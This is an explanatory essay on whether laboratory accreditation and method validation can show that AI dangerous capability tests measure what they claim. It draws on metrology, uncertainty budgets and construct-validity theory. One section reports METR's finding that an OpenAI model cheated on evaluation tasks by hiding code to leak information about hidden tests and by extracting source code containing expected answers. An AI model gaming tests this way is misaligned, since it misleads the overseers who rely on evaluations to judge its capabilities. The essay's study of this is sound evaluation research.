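# Can laboratory-style method validation show that dangerous capability tests measure what they claim to?

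## Dangerous capability tests and laboratory accreditation

A dangerous capability test is meant to inform judgements about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could contribute to serious harm, for example through weapons or cyber attacks. Laboratory accreditation is a much older practice in which an outside body examines a laboratory and formally recognises its competence to carry out listed tests. To be accredited, laboratories that analyse food, water, toys or explosives have to validate their methods by providing evidence that each measurement procedure meets requirements adequate for a stated intended use. Legislators and researchers now want a similar discipline for organisations that test AI models. However, people treat the result of a dangerous capability test as evidence about something nobody observed during the test, and it is unclear whether laboratory-style validation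 can support that inference.

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model on virology troubleshooting, and each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong. The model scores 62%. A regulator receives the result and wants to know whether the model would help novices develop a biological weapon.

The 62% score is made up for illustration, but the test has a real counterpart, the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it covers laboratory methods and experimental troubleshooting and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Of its 279 questions, 172 need images, which leaves 107 for a model tested on text alone. A score of 62% on those would be about 66 right answers. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text questions.

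Compared with that figure, 62% looks alarming, and perhaps it should. But the scale is odd, because the experts presumably run successful experiments in their work, yet they got only about one question in five right. A low score evidently does not mean that someone cannot do the work, so nobody should assume that a high score means that a model, or a beginner using the model, can. Beam's developers claim only that the test measures performance on practical virology knowledge, which falls well short of answering the regulator's question, and they warn against treating a text-only result as a result on the whole benchmark.

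### The tests, the testers and the decisions

Some dangerous capability tests are sets of written questions, such as WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge. Others give the model tasks to carry out. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tests how well AI agents complete realistic tasks on their own, and other researchers have tested models on cyber attack and on self-proliferation, the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common testing framework, briefly surveys this work and objects that most of the tests belong to a single developer or cover a single capability, and that nobody can combine the results into one profile of a model. A regulator may therefore have no way to compare reports from two developers.

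Developers test their own models and publish some of the results in a "system card", the report that accompanies a release. Government institutes and outside organisations also test them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced models, most of them in a handful of non-profits and government-backed institutes. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biological risk, and Transluce on models' internal workings.

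SecureBio would be a natural choice for the virology case, and its recent experience shows the conditions such evaluators work under. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs twenty business days or more. Four days is enough to run a question set but hardly enough to find out how the score changes with the prompt.

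Still, the results can affect important decisions. If a model does well on hacking or biology tests, its developer may train it to refuse certain requests from the public, or may hold back its release. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that leading developers have tied deployment decisions to their own capability thresholds, and that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols.

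Those thresholds are worded in terms of what people could do with a model, but much of the evidence that companies publish is about what the model does alone. OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats, and Anthropic to tracking whether its models "significantly help" people to deploy weapons of mass destruction. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, collected these commitments and found that the companies implement them with incompatible tasks and criteria.

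### From a score to the regulator's question

Terms from metrology, the science of measurement, and from psychological testing theory help describe that gap. The *measurand* is the quantity a measurement is meant to determine. In the virology case, it is the share of the 107 text questions that this version of the model answers correctly, given a fixed prompt, number of attempts and scoring rule.

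A *construct* is an attribute that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from performance, such as skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test result as a measure of the construct. If the model scored 62% only because the questions and answers were in its training data, the score would have next to no construct validity as a measure of troubleshooting skill, even if the evaluator had counted the right answers perfectly. According to *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), many benchmarks "fail to measure what they claim to measure", especially those their makers present as tests of general ability, and professional exams have a similar weakness when people use them to judge how well a model would do the job.

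A *criterion* is an outcome that is observed independently of a test and can be used to check the test's results. For the virology test, one criterion would be whether beginners in a supervised laboratory manage to grow a harmless virus.

*Uplift* is the difference that access to an AI model makes to what a given person or group can achieve, compared with not having it. If 2 of 40 beginners finish a laboratory task with ordinary web searches, and 6 of 40 finish it when they also have the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to express it as a ratio:

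U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

In the example, U is 3. When nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that as a flag that the model has made something newly possible. In small groups, the flag is sensitive to luck. If 6 of 40 assisted beginners succeed and none of 40 unaided beginners do, U is infinite, but a single lucky success in the unaided group lowers it to 6. The difference between the two success rates falls only from 15 to 12.5 percentage points, which is a reason to report both measures.

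Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for a third arm in every such experiment, in which the model does the task alone. Without that arm, researchers cannot tell whether the participants worked with the model or simply passed on its answers.

A *proxy task* is a safer or cheaper task that testers use in place of the harmful one. For example, beginners might grow a harmless virus because no ethics board would let them grow a dangerous one. The virology questions are a proxy in two ways, since written answers stand in for lab work and ordinary virology stands in for work on a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict what happens in real settings, especially when people and models work together.

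The regulator who starts from the 62% score has to make three inferences, any of which could fail while the others hold. The first is that the score reflects skill and not recall. The second is that the model's skill can help a beginner, who may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The third is that whatever the beginner then manages with a harmless organism would carry over to a dangerous one, which nobody can responsibly test.

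### How a laboratory earns accreditation

A laboratory seeking accreditation first writes down its procedure and validates it. The usual reference is ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard on the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. The laboratory then applies to an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or the programme that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs in the United States.

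NIST's *About NVLAP* describes the next stages. Assessors visit the laboratory, which then corrects any problems they find. The laboratory also takes part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser typically sends the same material to several laboratories and compares their results. After a technical evaluation, NIST issues a certificate and a "scope of accreditation" that lists the tests covered. Accreditation bodies must themselves meet international requirements, and since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has been the international authority in the field, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

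The list of accredited tests is narrower than most outsiders would expect. Element Materials Technology Environmental UK, for example, is a company that tests for asbestos. Its UKAS *Schedule of Accreditation* (March 2026) specifies the material, the property measured, the method and the place for each test. One entry is for counting asbestos fibres in air by drawing the air through a membrane filter and examining the filter under a phase contrast microscope, following a procedure the company based on official British guidance. The accreditation covers this test in the company's mobile laboratory, but it covers identifying the type of asbestos in building material only at fixed sites and temporary facilities.

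The schedule does not cover how asbestos affects the lungs. A fibre count is useful because other researchers spent decades studying people who breathed asbestos, and their work shows what a given count means for a worker's health. No research on that scale shows what a virology score means.

NIST says its accreditation is "solely a finding of laboratory competence" and guarantees neither the laboratory's performance nor its data. UKAS assessors, however, look at the "validity and appropriateness of test methods" as well as whether staff follow the manual. Both statements are accurate, and much of the disagreement over accrediting AI evaluators comes from reading only one of them.

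ANAB (2026), an American accreditation body, announced in June that it had accredited a laboratory at the chip maker NVIDIA to inspect the safety of AI in physical machines such as robots. The accreditation is under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, and the work has little to do with weapons or cyber attacks. But Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that there are not yet any criteria or institutions for accrediting the organisations that evaluate AI models.

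If the virology evaluator did exist, it would fix the question set, the prompt, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, run the test many times, ask a second team to repeat it, and report how widely the scores scatter. An assessor could check every part of that. The entry on the accreditation schedule might then read "language models; share of correct answers to 107 text questions on virology; in-house procedure", with a version number. The entry would be respectable, but it would leave the regulator's question about novices unanswered.

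### Two readings of validation

The question is urgent in late 2026 because governments have begun to recognise evaluators before anyone has settled what their methods must show. On 9 September California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they create a compulsory register of AI auditors and a voluntary status of "independent verification organisation" for outside bodies that the state designates to assess AI systems against set criteria. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged the same month to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and in November an expert panel recommended that California require independent testing and license the auditors.

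To earn the Californian designation, an organisation must show, among other things, "documented methods" of evaluation. A documented method can still be bad, and whether validation would expose it depends on what "validation" means, since people use the word in two ways.

On the narrow reading, validation concerns how well a procedure performs. The evaluator shows that the virology test measures the intended quantity, that repeated runs agree within a known margin, and that another competent team gets the same result. These checks concern only the measurand, the quantity being measured, so a method could do very well on all of them and the regulator could still learn nothing about weapons.

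On the broad reading, validation concerns fitness for an intended use, a phrase that appears in ISO/IEC 17025. If the intended use is to decide whether novices should have access to a model, the evaluator needs evidence that the score is relevant to that decision. Validating the method then includes gathering evidence about the construct, meaning the capability the test is supposed to measure, and about some criterion outside the test.

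Kalkar and colleagues give some support to each reading. They point out that showing an evaluator can apply a method properly does not establish that the method can support the claims people want to make with it, which is the weakness of the narrow reading. They also cite regulators who ask for more. The US Food and Drug Administration wants data showing that a drug maker's analytical procedures suit their intended purpose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its guidance on computer models of reactor accidents, looks for comparisons between the models' predictions and experimental data. The nuclear case is more instructive for AI because engineers cannot stage a full reactor accident to check a model, just as virologists cannot hand a pathogen to beginners, but the regulator still expects a comparison with experiment.

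Under the broad reading, a method is valid only for a particular use. The evaluator might validate the virology test for ranking successive versions of a model by their knowledge of laboratory practice but fail to validate it for decisions about public access, even though the questions, scoring and margin of error are the same in both cases.

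## What method validation shows about a test result

Both readings depend on the phrase "intended use", which is part of the formal vocabulary of measurement. Metrologists take their definitions from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), in which eight international organisations take part. The third edition came out in 2008, with corrections in 2012. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) is a draft of the fourth edition, and national standards bodies voted on it between April and July. It keeps entries for validation, measurand and definitional uncertainty.

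JCGM's *validation* entry defines validation as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". Verification, in the vocabulary's definition quoted by CFMetrologie's *What is a verification?*, means providing objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements. A laboratory validating a procedure must therefore show that the procedure meets the requirements and that the requirements are good enough for the purpose.

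Suppose the virology evaluator requires repeated runs to agree within three points. Running the test twenty times would verify that. Whether three points is adequate depends on the use. It is enough to distinguish two versions of a model that score 40% and 62%, but too imprecise if the versions differ by one point. The definition doesn't say who judges adequacy or on what evidence, and the dispute over construct evidence starts there.

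The vocabulary gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for nitrogen in human serum. Serum contains proteins and salts that can interfere with the chemistry, so good results with water do not show that the procedure works for serum. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines *validation* similarly and adds that the conditions of use during validation can be real or simulated. Testers of dangerous capabilities need the simulated option because they can hardly ever use the real conditions.

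JCGM defines a *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition had "particular quantity subject to measurement", and the change separates what the laboratory wants to know from what its instrument acts on. For example, a voltmeter draws a little current from a battery, which lowers the voltage across the terminals during the measurement. The measurand is the voltage of the undisturbed battery, which the technician can calculate from the internal resistances of the battery and the meter.

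That definition allows the measurand of a virology test to be uplift, with the score as only the reading on the meter. But the technician can correct the voltage because physicists know how the two voltages are related, and nobody has a formula that turns a share of right answers into a change in novices' success at the bench. Until someone finds one, an evaluator can honestly name only the score as the measurand. That is hard to reconcile with a note to JCGM's *measurement* entry, which requires a description of the quantity "commensurate with the intended use" of the result.

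*Definitional uncertainty* is the part of the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand. JCGM calls it the practical minimum for any measurement of that quantity. For example, most people are slightly taller in the morning than in the evening, so "her height" has no single value to the millimetre. Adding "at eight in the morning" to the definition would reduce this uncertainty, but using a better ruler would not.

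A test score is ambiguous whenever its definition leaves out something that affects it. If a model scores 62% with one attempt at each question and 71% when the evaluator counts the best of five (both figures are invented), then "the model's score on the virology test" has at least two correct values. Running the test a thousand times would determine both values very precisely but would not help anyone choose between them.

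### What clause 7.2.2 requires

According to *Validation of Methods*, an unofficial online reproduction of ISO/IEC 17025 clause 7.2.2, a laboratory must validate non-standard methods, methods it developed itself, and standard methods that it has modified or uses outside their intended scope. The validation must be "as extensive as necessary to meet the needs of the given application". The clause would cover most dangerous capability tests, since evaluators generally write their own.

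The clause lists six techniques, which a laboratory can use alone or in combination. Each has some counterpart in the virology case, although one is not yet feasible.

| Technique in clause 7.2.2 | What the virology evaluator could do |
|---|---|
| Check bias and precision against reference standards or materials | Feed the scoring software prepared answers of which a known number are right |
| Assess systematically the factors that influence the result | Vary the prompt, the number of attempts and the tools the model has, and record the effect of each |
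| Test robustness by varying controlled parameters | Reword the instructions slightly or reorder the answer options |
| Compare results with those of other validated methods | Nothing yet, because no other validated method exists |
| Compare results between laboratories | Give the same model and written procedure to a second team |
| Evaluate the uncertainty of the results | Draw up an uncertainty budget |

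If the laboratory changes a validated method, it must determine the effect of the change and validate the method again if the original validation no longer holds. It must also keep records, including a statement on the method's validity that details its "fitness for the intended use". So an accredited evaluator would have to state in writing what the virology test is fit for, and an assessor could ask to see that statement.

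The clause also requires a method's performance characteristics, as the laboratory assesses them for the intended use, to be relevant to the customer's needs. The clause's examples include measurement range, limit of detection, bias, repeatability and selectivity. Eurachem's *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (2025), a guide that a European network of analytical chemists has updated since 1998, explains each characteristic and how much work a validation study should involve. In a leaflet on the guide, Eurachem (2025) advises that the report let the customer readily interpret the data and draw appropriate conclusions.

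Most of these characteristics describe how well a result matches the quantity in the sample. The interesting one for AI is selectivity, which in chemistry means that a method responds to the substance of interest and not to something else in the sample. A model that memorised the answer key poses no selectivity problem if the evaluator defines the measurand as the share of right answers, because its answers are right. But if the evaluator claims to measure troubleshooting skill, memorised answers are interference that the laboratory has to deal with, because they undermine construct validity. The clause applies in both cases, but how much the laboratory must do to meet it depends on the measurand the evaluator chooses.

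### A worked uncertainty budget

Reading a laboratory's statement of error also requires the terms *precision* and *trueness*. Precision is how closely repeated results agree under stated conditions. JCGM (2012) distinguishes *repeatability*, which is precision when the same operators repeat the same procedure with the same equipment in the same place over a short time, from *reproducibility*, which is precision when the place, operators and equipment differ. Trueness is how close the average of endlessly repeated results would come to a reference value.

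A test can have excellent precision but poor trueness. Suppose the answer key to a 300-question test contains 12 mistakes, and a model answers all 12 of those questions correctly. Every run will then give a score four percentage points too low, and the runs will agree with each other and with those of any other laboratory that uses the same key. Only a comparison with something more accurate than the key, such as a fresh review by virologists, would expose the error.

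An *uncertainty budget* lists the components of the uncertainty and describes how the laboratory combined them. The numbers in the following example are invented. The evaluator draws 300 questions at random from a much larger pool, and the model answers 186 (62%) correctly. The measurand is the share of the whole pool that the model would answer correctly.

The first component of the uncertainty comes from the random selection of questions. For a proportion p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.62 and n = 300, that is √(0.2356/300), or 2.8 percentage points. The second comes from differences between laboratories that run the same written procedure with slightly different software and settings. In this example, their results have a standard deviation of 3 points. Independent components combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

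| Component | Calculation | Uncertainty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | √(0.62 × 0.38 / 300) | 2.8 |
| Differences between laboratories | Standard deviation of their results | 3.0 |
| Combined | √(2.8² + 3.0²) | 4.1 |
| Expanded, with a coverage factor of 2 | 2 × 4.1 | 8.2 |

The *coverage factor* widens the combined figure into an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Laboratories usually use a factor of 2, which gives a probability of roughly 95% if the errors follow a normal distribution. The evaluator would report 62%, plus or minus about 8 points.

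The budget helps an evaluator decide where to spend money. Quadrupling the test to 1,200 questions would halve the first component to 1.4 points but reduce the expanded uncertainty only from 8.2 to 6.6, because the disagreement between laboratories would remain. Tightening the written procedure might reduce it more. JCGM also lets a laboratory estimate components without statistics, for example from experience. If the evaluator suspects errors in the answer key and adds a 2-point component for them, the expanded uncertainty rises to about 9.

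A laboratory accounts for a result's intended use by setting a *target uncertainty* in advance, the largest uncertainty acceptable for that use. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60%. A result of 62%, plus or minus 8, cannot show whether the model is above that threshold, so the evaluator should say that the method is unfit for that decision. This check is useful, but the evaluator takes the 60% threshold as given, and even a target uncertainty of one point would not justify it.

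Every line of the uncertainty budget describes how far the share of right answers might be off, and none concerns uplift. Two models could both score 62%, with identical budgets, and differ in how much they help beginners. One might give answers that a beginner can follow, and in a trial raise the number of beginners who finish a laboratory task from 2 in 40 to 6 in 40. The other might give correct answers that presuppose a year of training, so that 2 in 40 finish with or without it.

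Measuring uplift requires an experiment with people, which has its own uncertainty budget. For the first model's ten-point uplift, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/40 + 0.05 × 0.95/40), or 6.6 points, so the expanded uncertainty from chance alone is about 13 points. The result would be compatible with no uplift. The regulator might still find this imprecise measurement of uplift more useful than a precise measurement of the test score, though the experiment would certainly cost more.

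### Quantities that exist only through a method

Laboratories have long worked with results whose meaning depends on the method used. To measure the fat in a biscuit by solvent extraction, an analyst dries and grinds the sample, washes it for a set number of hours with a solvent such as petroleum ether, evaporates the solvent and weighs the residue. The residue is mostly fat but contains some waxes and pigments, and some of the fat stays in the biscuit, bound to protein or starch. Using another solvent, or treating the biscuit with acid first, gives a different weight.

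Chemists call a quantity a *method-defined measurand* when it has no meaning apart from the procedure that yields it. For example, a laboratory may report the fat that a named solvent extracts under a named procedure, and the result of following that procedure properly is correct by convention. Laboratories can still get it wrong by stopping the extraction early, leaving water in the sample or using a faulty balance, and validation can check for these errors. However, comparing the result with that of a different kind of method cannot reveal a bias, because the other method measures something else.

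Dietary fibre is a similar case. In the common methods, enzymes digest the starch and protein in a food, and the analyst weighs what remains and makes some corrections. Laboratories can agree closely on the grams of fibre in a loaf without anyone having settled how that fibre affects the heart. As with asbestos, other researchers study the health effects, and the laboratory would not have to alter its validation records if their conclusions changed.

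Hardness testing shows how such a number can be used to predict other things. In one version of the Rockwell test, a technician presses a diamond cone into steel and reads the hardness from the depth of the dent. JCGM notes that quantities of this kind are related to other quantities only empirically. To predict a tool's wear from its hardness, an engineer first has to measure how quickly tools of known hardness wear.

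A benchmark score fits this description well. The share of right answers to a fixed list of questions, under a fixed prompt and scoring rule, exists only once somebody asks the questions. An evaluator can validate the procedure without deciding what the share means for biological weapons. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose. If so, evaluators could adopt the chemists' solution and report "virology score, by procedure X, version 3".

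The comparison has limits. A convention works because many laboratories follow the same text, and AI evaluators mostly do not. In *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, Truong and Koyejo complain that leaderboards report scores without specifying the scale on which they are defined. Evaluators also have a reason for secrecy that chemists lack. A chemist can publish an extraction procedure in full without changing the biscuits, but an evaluator who publishes the test questions risks their ending up in the next model's training data. If the evaluator then has to replace the questions, clause 7.2.2 would require finding out whether the original validation still holds.

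A method-defined score can mislead when it is reported without its procedure, and press releases tend to leave the procedure out. The omission matters little on a food packet, where buyers can read "fat" without knowing which solvent the test used. It matters much more in a system card, because readers who see only "biological capability: 62%" are likely to take the number for a statement about weapons.

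### One model, three time horizons

An AI model can find ways around a test, unlike a biscuit, which does not interfere with its own extraction. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using its Time Horizon 1.1 suite. This set of software tasks yields a "50% time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time.

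METR detected more cheating in the model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

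The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR said it did not consider any of the numbers "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities", and that 270 hours is well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the case to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

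Part of this spread is ordinary statistical uncertainty. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. More tasks and more runs could narrow that interval, but not the gap between the rows. The gap arises because "the longest task the model can do" doesn't specify whether a solution obtained by cheating counts, which makes it an unusually clear case of definitional uncertainty.

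A metrologist might object that METR does define what it measures. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, so the quantity measured is the horizon under that rule, and the result is 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. An accredited laboratory could report this result, and another laboratory using the same rule and detection method might well confirm it.

METR wants to know what the model is capable of. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, in which case counting a failure understates its ability, or it might have cheated because it could not do the task. The technician testing the battery could correct for the voltmeter, but METR cannot work out what the model would have done if it had not cheated. METR can apply its rule only to the cheating it notices. It also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often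 a model cheats.

The case resembles the nitrogen example. A procedure that works on models that seldom cheat may need fresh validation for a model that often does, much as a procedure validated for water needs fresh validation for serum. METR checked how the scoring rule affected the result, which is a kind of systematic assessment listed in clause 7.2.2, and published what it found. If it had followed its standard method without this check, it would have reported a single figure that a second team could reproduce but that METR itself would not have trusted.

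METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which had led it to believe the model was not significantly ahead of others. The judgement may well be right, but METR did not base it on the time horizon.

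Readers also need to consider that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it warns the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight. Validating the time horizon method would not have changed the terms of the work.

### Whether AI behaviour has a measurand

In the talk *Framing Issues of Measurement in AI*, Luca Mari (2026), who works on the foundations of measurement, asks whether any evaluation of a learning system has a well-designed measuring system, and whether the quality of the learning system's behaviour is a well-defined measurand (the quantity to be measured).

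His answer depends on the system. For traditional machine learning, such as a spam filter, the measurand is well defined because people can label the messages and count the filter's mistakes. The remaining problems are familiar, such as training data that do not represent the population. For generative models that answer single questions, such as translation systems, he considers the measurand "not so well defined", because reasonable people disagree about which translation is better and may have no shared criteria for settling it. He rates this problem as hard and partially solved.

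Conversational systems are the hardest to evaluate because the quality of a reply depends on everything that came before it. Mari knew of no benchmark designed specifically for such context-dependent tasks and rates the problem "unsolved, very hard". He also sees evaluating chatbots that use tools or interact with each other as an open issue, and he worries about systems that learn to do well on the test itself. The METR result came five months later and is consistent with his argument.

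Perrier is harsher about the whole field, describing AI evaluation as "a sort of wild-west of largely incommensurable practices". He argues that AI is harder to measure than length because attributes such as capability and alignment overlap or lack clear definitions, systems change with further training, evaluators have to infer most of what they want to measure, and performance varies with context.

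Part of his remedy comes from the mathematical theory of measurement, in which a scale is possible only if the things measured can be put in a consistent order. Suppose model A beats B on written questions, B beats C on agent tasks, and C beats A at helping beginners. No single number for "biological capability" could represent these results. However, his paper outlines a research programme, and evaluators could not yet use it to validate anything.

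Under Mari's scheme, the share of right answers in the virology case is similar to the spam filter case, provided that experts agree on the answer key. But advising a beginner over several weeks of laboratory work is a conversation, with no agreed way to grade it.

An experimenter can measure uplift by counting how many people finish a task, without judging any of the model's replies, so the regulator does not need a grade for the conversation. But the experimenter must define in detail who the beginners are, what they may consult without the model, how much time they have, which task they attempt and what counts as finishing it. Every detail left open adds to the definitional uncertainty, and changing any detail may change the answer.

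## What construct validity requires of a capability test

Even when an evaluator defines a score carefully, the regulator in the virology case still has to infer something that nobody observed. Psychologists have the same problem when they use a questionnaire to judge how anxious someone is, and they have argued since the 1950s about what justifies the inference. Under each of the three most influential accounts, the evaluator would need to collect different evidence.

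### Three accounts of a valid test

Cronbach and Meehl, two members of the American Psychological Association committee that introduced the term "construct validity", explain when a test needs it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They begin with the easy case, in which the tester has a definite criterion, such as an employer who has no interest in how well applicants handle wooden blocks but uses a block test because it predicts something that matters on the job. Construct validation becomes necessary when testers accept no criterion, and no defined body of content, as a fully adequate definition of the quality they want to measure.

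Their worked example is an imaginary test X. Scores on it correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain all of these results and ambition would not, so psychologists can be fairly confident that X measures anxiety.

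Such a web of predicted relations is called a *nomological network*, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). For the virology test, the evaluator would write down predictions before testing anything. Models with high scores should also write laboratory protocols that virologists rate highly, and they should do fairly well at troubleshooting in bacteriology. A model that learned from no virology papers should do worse on the test. Practising virologists should outscore chemists, but experts score so low on the text questions that chemists have little room to score lower, so the comparison would need many participants. Cronbach and Meehl warn that if a prediction fails, the correlation alone is not enough to tell whether the fault lies in one test, in the other, or in the idea of the construct.

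Samuel Messick offered a different account in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, summarises their question as whether evidence and assumptions warrant the inferences people draw from a score. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) Messick also called for examining the ethical consequences of using a score. The standards that American educational and psychological testers follow similarly define validity in terms of the interpretation of scores for proposed uses.

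An evaluator who followed Messick and Kane would write out each step of the argument: the model answered 66 of 107 questions correctly; it would do about as well on other questions of this kind; it does well because it can troubleshoot, not because it has seen the answers; a beginner could draw on that skill in a laboratory; therefore, the developer should restrict access. Each step needs its own evidence, and the evaluator would also have to consider what honest researchers lose if restricting access is the wrong decision.

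Some of these steps need much more evidence than others. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Little further evidence is needed to claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, since olympiad problems often use the same techniques. Much more is needed to claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems barely test. They add that a test too weak to support the ambitious claim may still support the modest one. A virology evaluator could therefore use a fresh batch of questions to support the claim that a model will answer new questions of the same kind, but would need quite different evidence for any claim about beginners.

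*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because temperature is real and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract.

Under Borsboom's causal account of validity, the evaluator would have to show that the model has something like a troubleshooting skill and that more of it produces higher scores. AI developers can run an experiment on this that psychologists cannot run on people. They can train two copies of a model, one with virology papers and one without, and compare the scores. A large gap would show that something the model learned from the papers raised its score. It would not show whether that was a skill or a store of facts, so it would not establish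 that the test is a valid measure of skill.

The accounts also differ on what validity is a property of, which matters to anyone hoping to certify a test. Borsboom treats it as a property of the test, while Messick and Kane treat it as a property of each interpretation and use, which is close to the broad reading of laboratory validation.

### Freiesleben's case for networks

The philosopher Freiesleben argues that people who test language models should follow Cronbach and Meehl's network account. He objects to the causal account on the grounds that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Researchers who look inside models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but nothing that convincingly corresponds to reasoning as a whole. If a defender of the causal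 account instead identifies a capability with the behaviour itself, Freiesleben replies that one behaviour generally does not cause another. That leaves only correlations, which the network account already uses.

He faults Messick and Kane for saying too little about what a test measures. They concentrate on the inferences drawn from the score, and he thinks nobody can judge those without first settling what "reasoning" means. He notes that Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

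In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers first write down which tasks make up a capability and how it should relate to other capabilities. They then build a benchmark for each task, test many models, and compare the correlations between scores with their predictions. Where the two conflict, they revise either the benchmarks or the network of tasks and capabilities they wrote down. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted hierarchy of human mental abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and a general factor on top. He concedes that reasoning in language models may have a different place in the hierarchy.

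Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's view that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size," and responds that a real causal structure would produce correlations, so finding the predicted correlations is at least a necessary condition for validity. That is right, but a regulator who wants to act on a score is looking for something closer to a sufficient condition.

Borsboom also doubted that a place in a network could determine the meaning of many psychological terms. Freiesleben thinks the difficulty is partly practical, since psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of constructs while evaluators can easily run one model on hundreds of tasks. But models resemble one another in ways that people don't. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) argues that a model's size predicts its performance so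 strongly that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for size. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities produce scores with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it fit the data more parsimoniously than the psychologists' usual method. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an earlier method that uses capabilities extracted from benchmark scores, rather than size, to predict performance on other tasks.

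Kearns worked with general benchmarks, but the warning applies to the virology test. If models with high virology scores also write better protocols, the evaluator might count this as a successful prediction, though it shows only that large models do well at both.

Messick and Kane could reply that Freiesleben has partly conceded their case. He writes that the network account would benefit from their tradition if attention moved to the legal or ethical implications of benchmark scores, and with dangerous capability tests it already has. His argument is persuasive on what it means to call a language model a good reasoner, but whether beginners should have access to a model is a question about use.

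Drawing the network is also hard in practice. Freiesleben can borrow a mature theory of reasoning, but it is hard to see where a comparable theory of weapon-building skill would come from. Even where theories exist, psychologists seldom draw the networks. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with them, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

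### When tests agree for the wrong reasons

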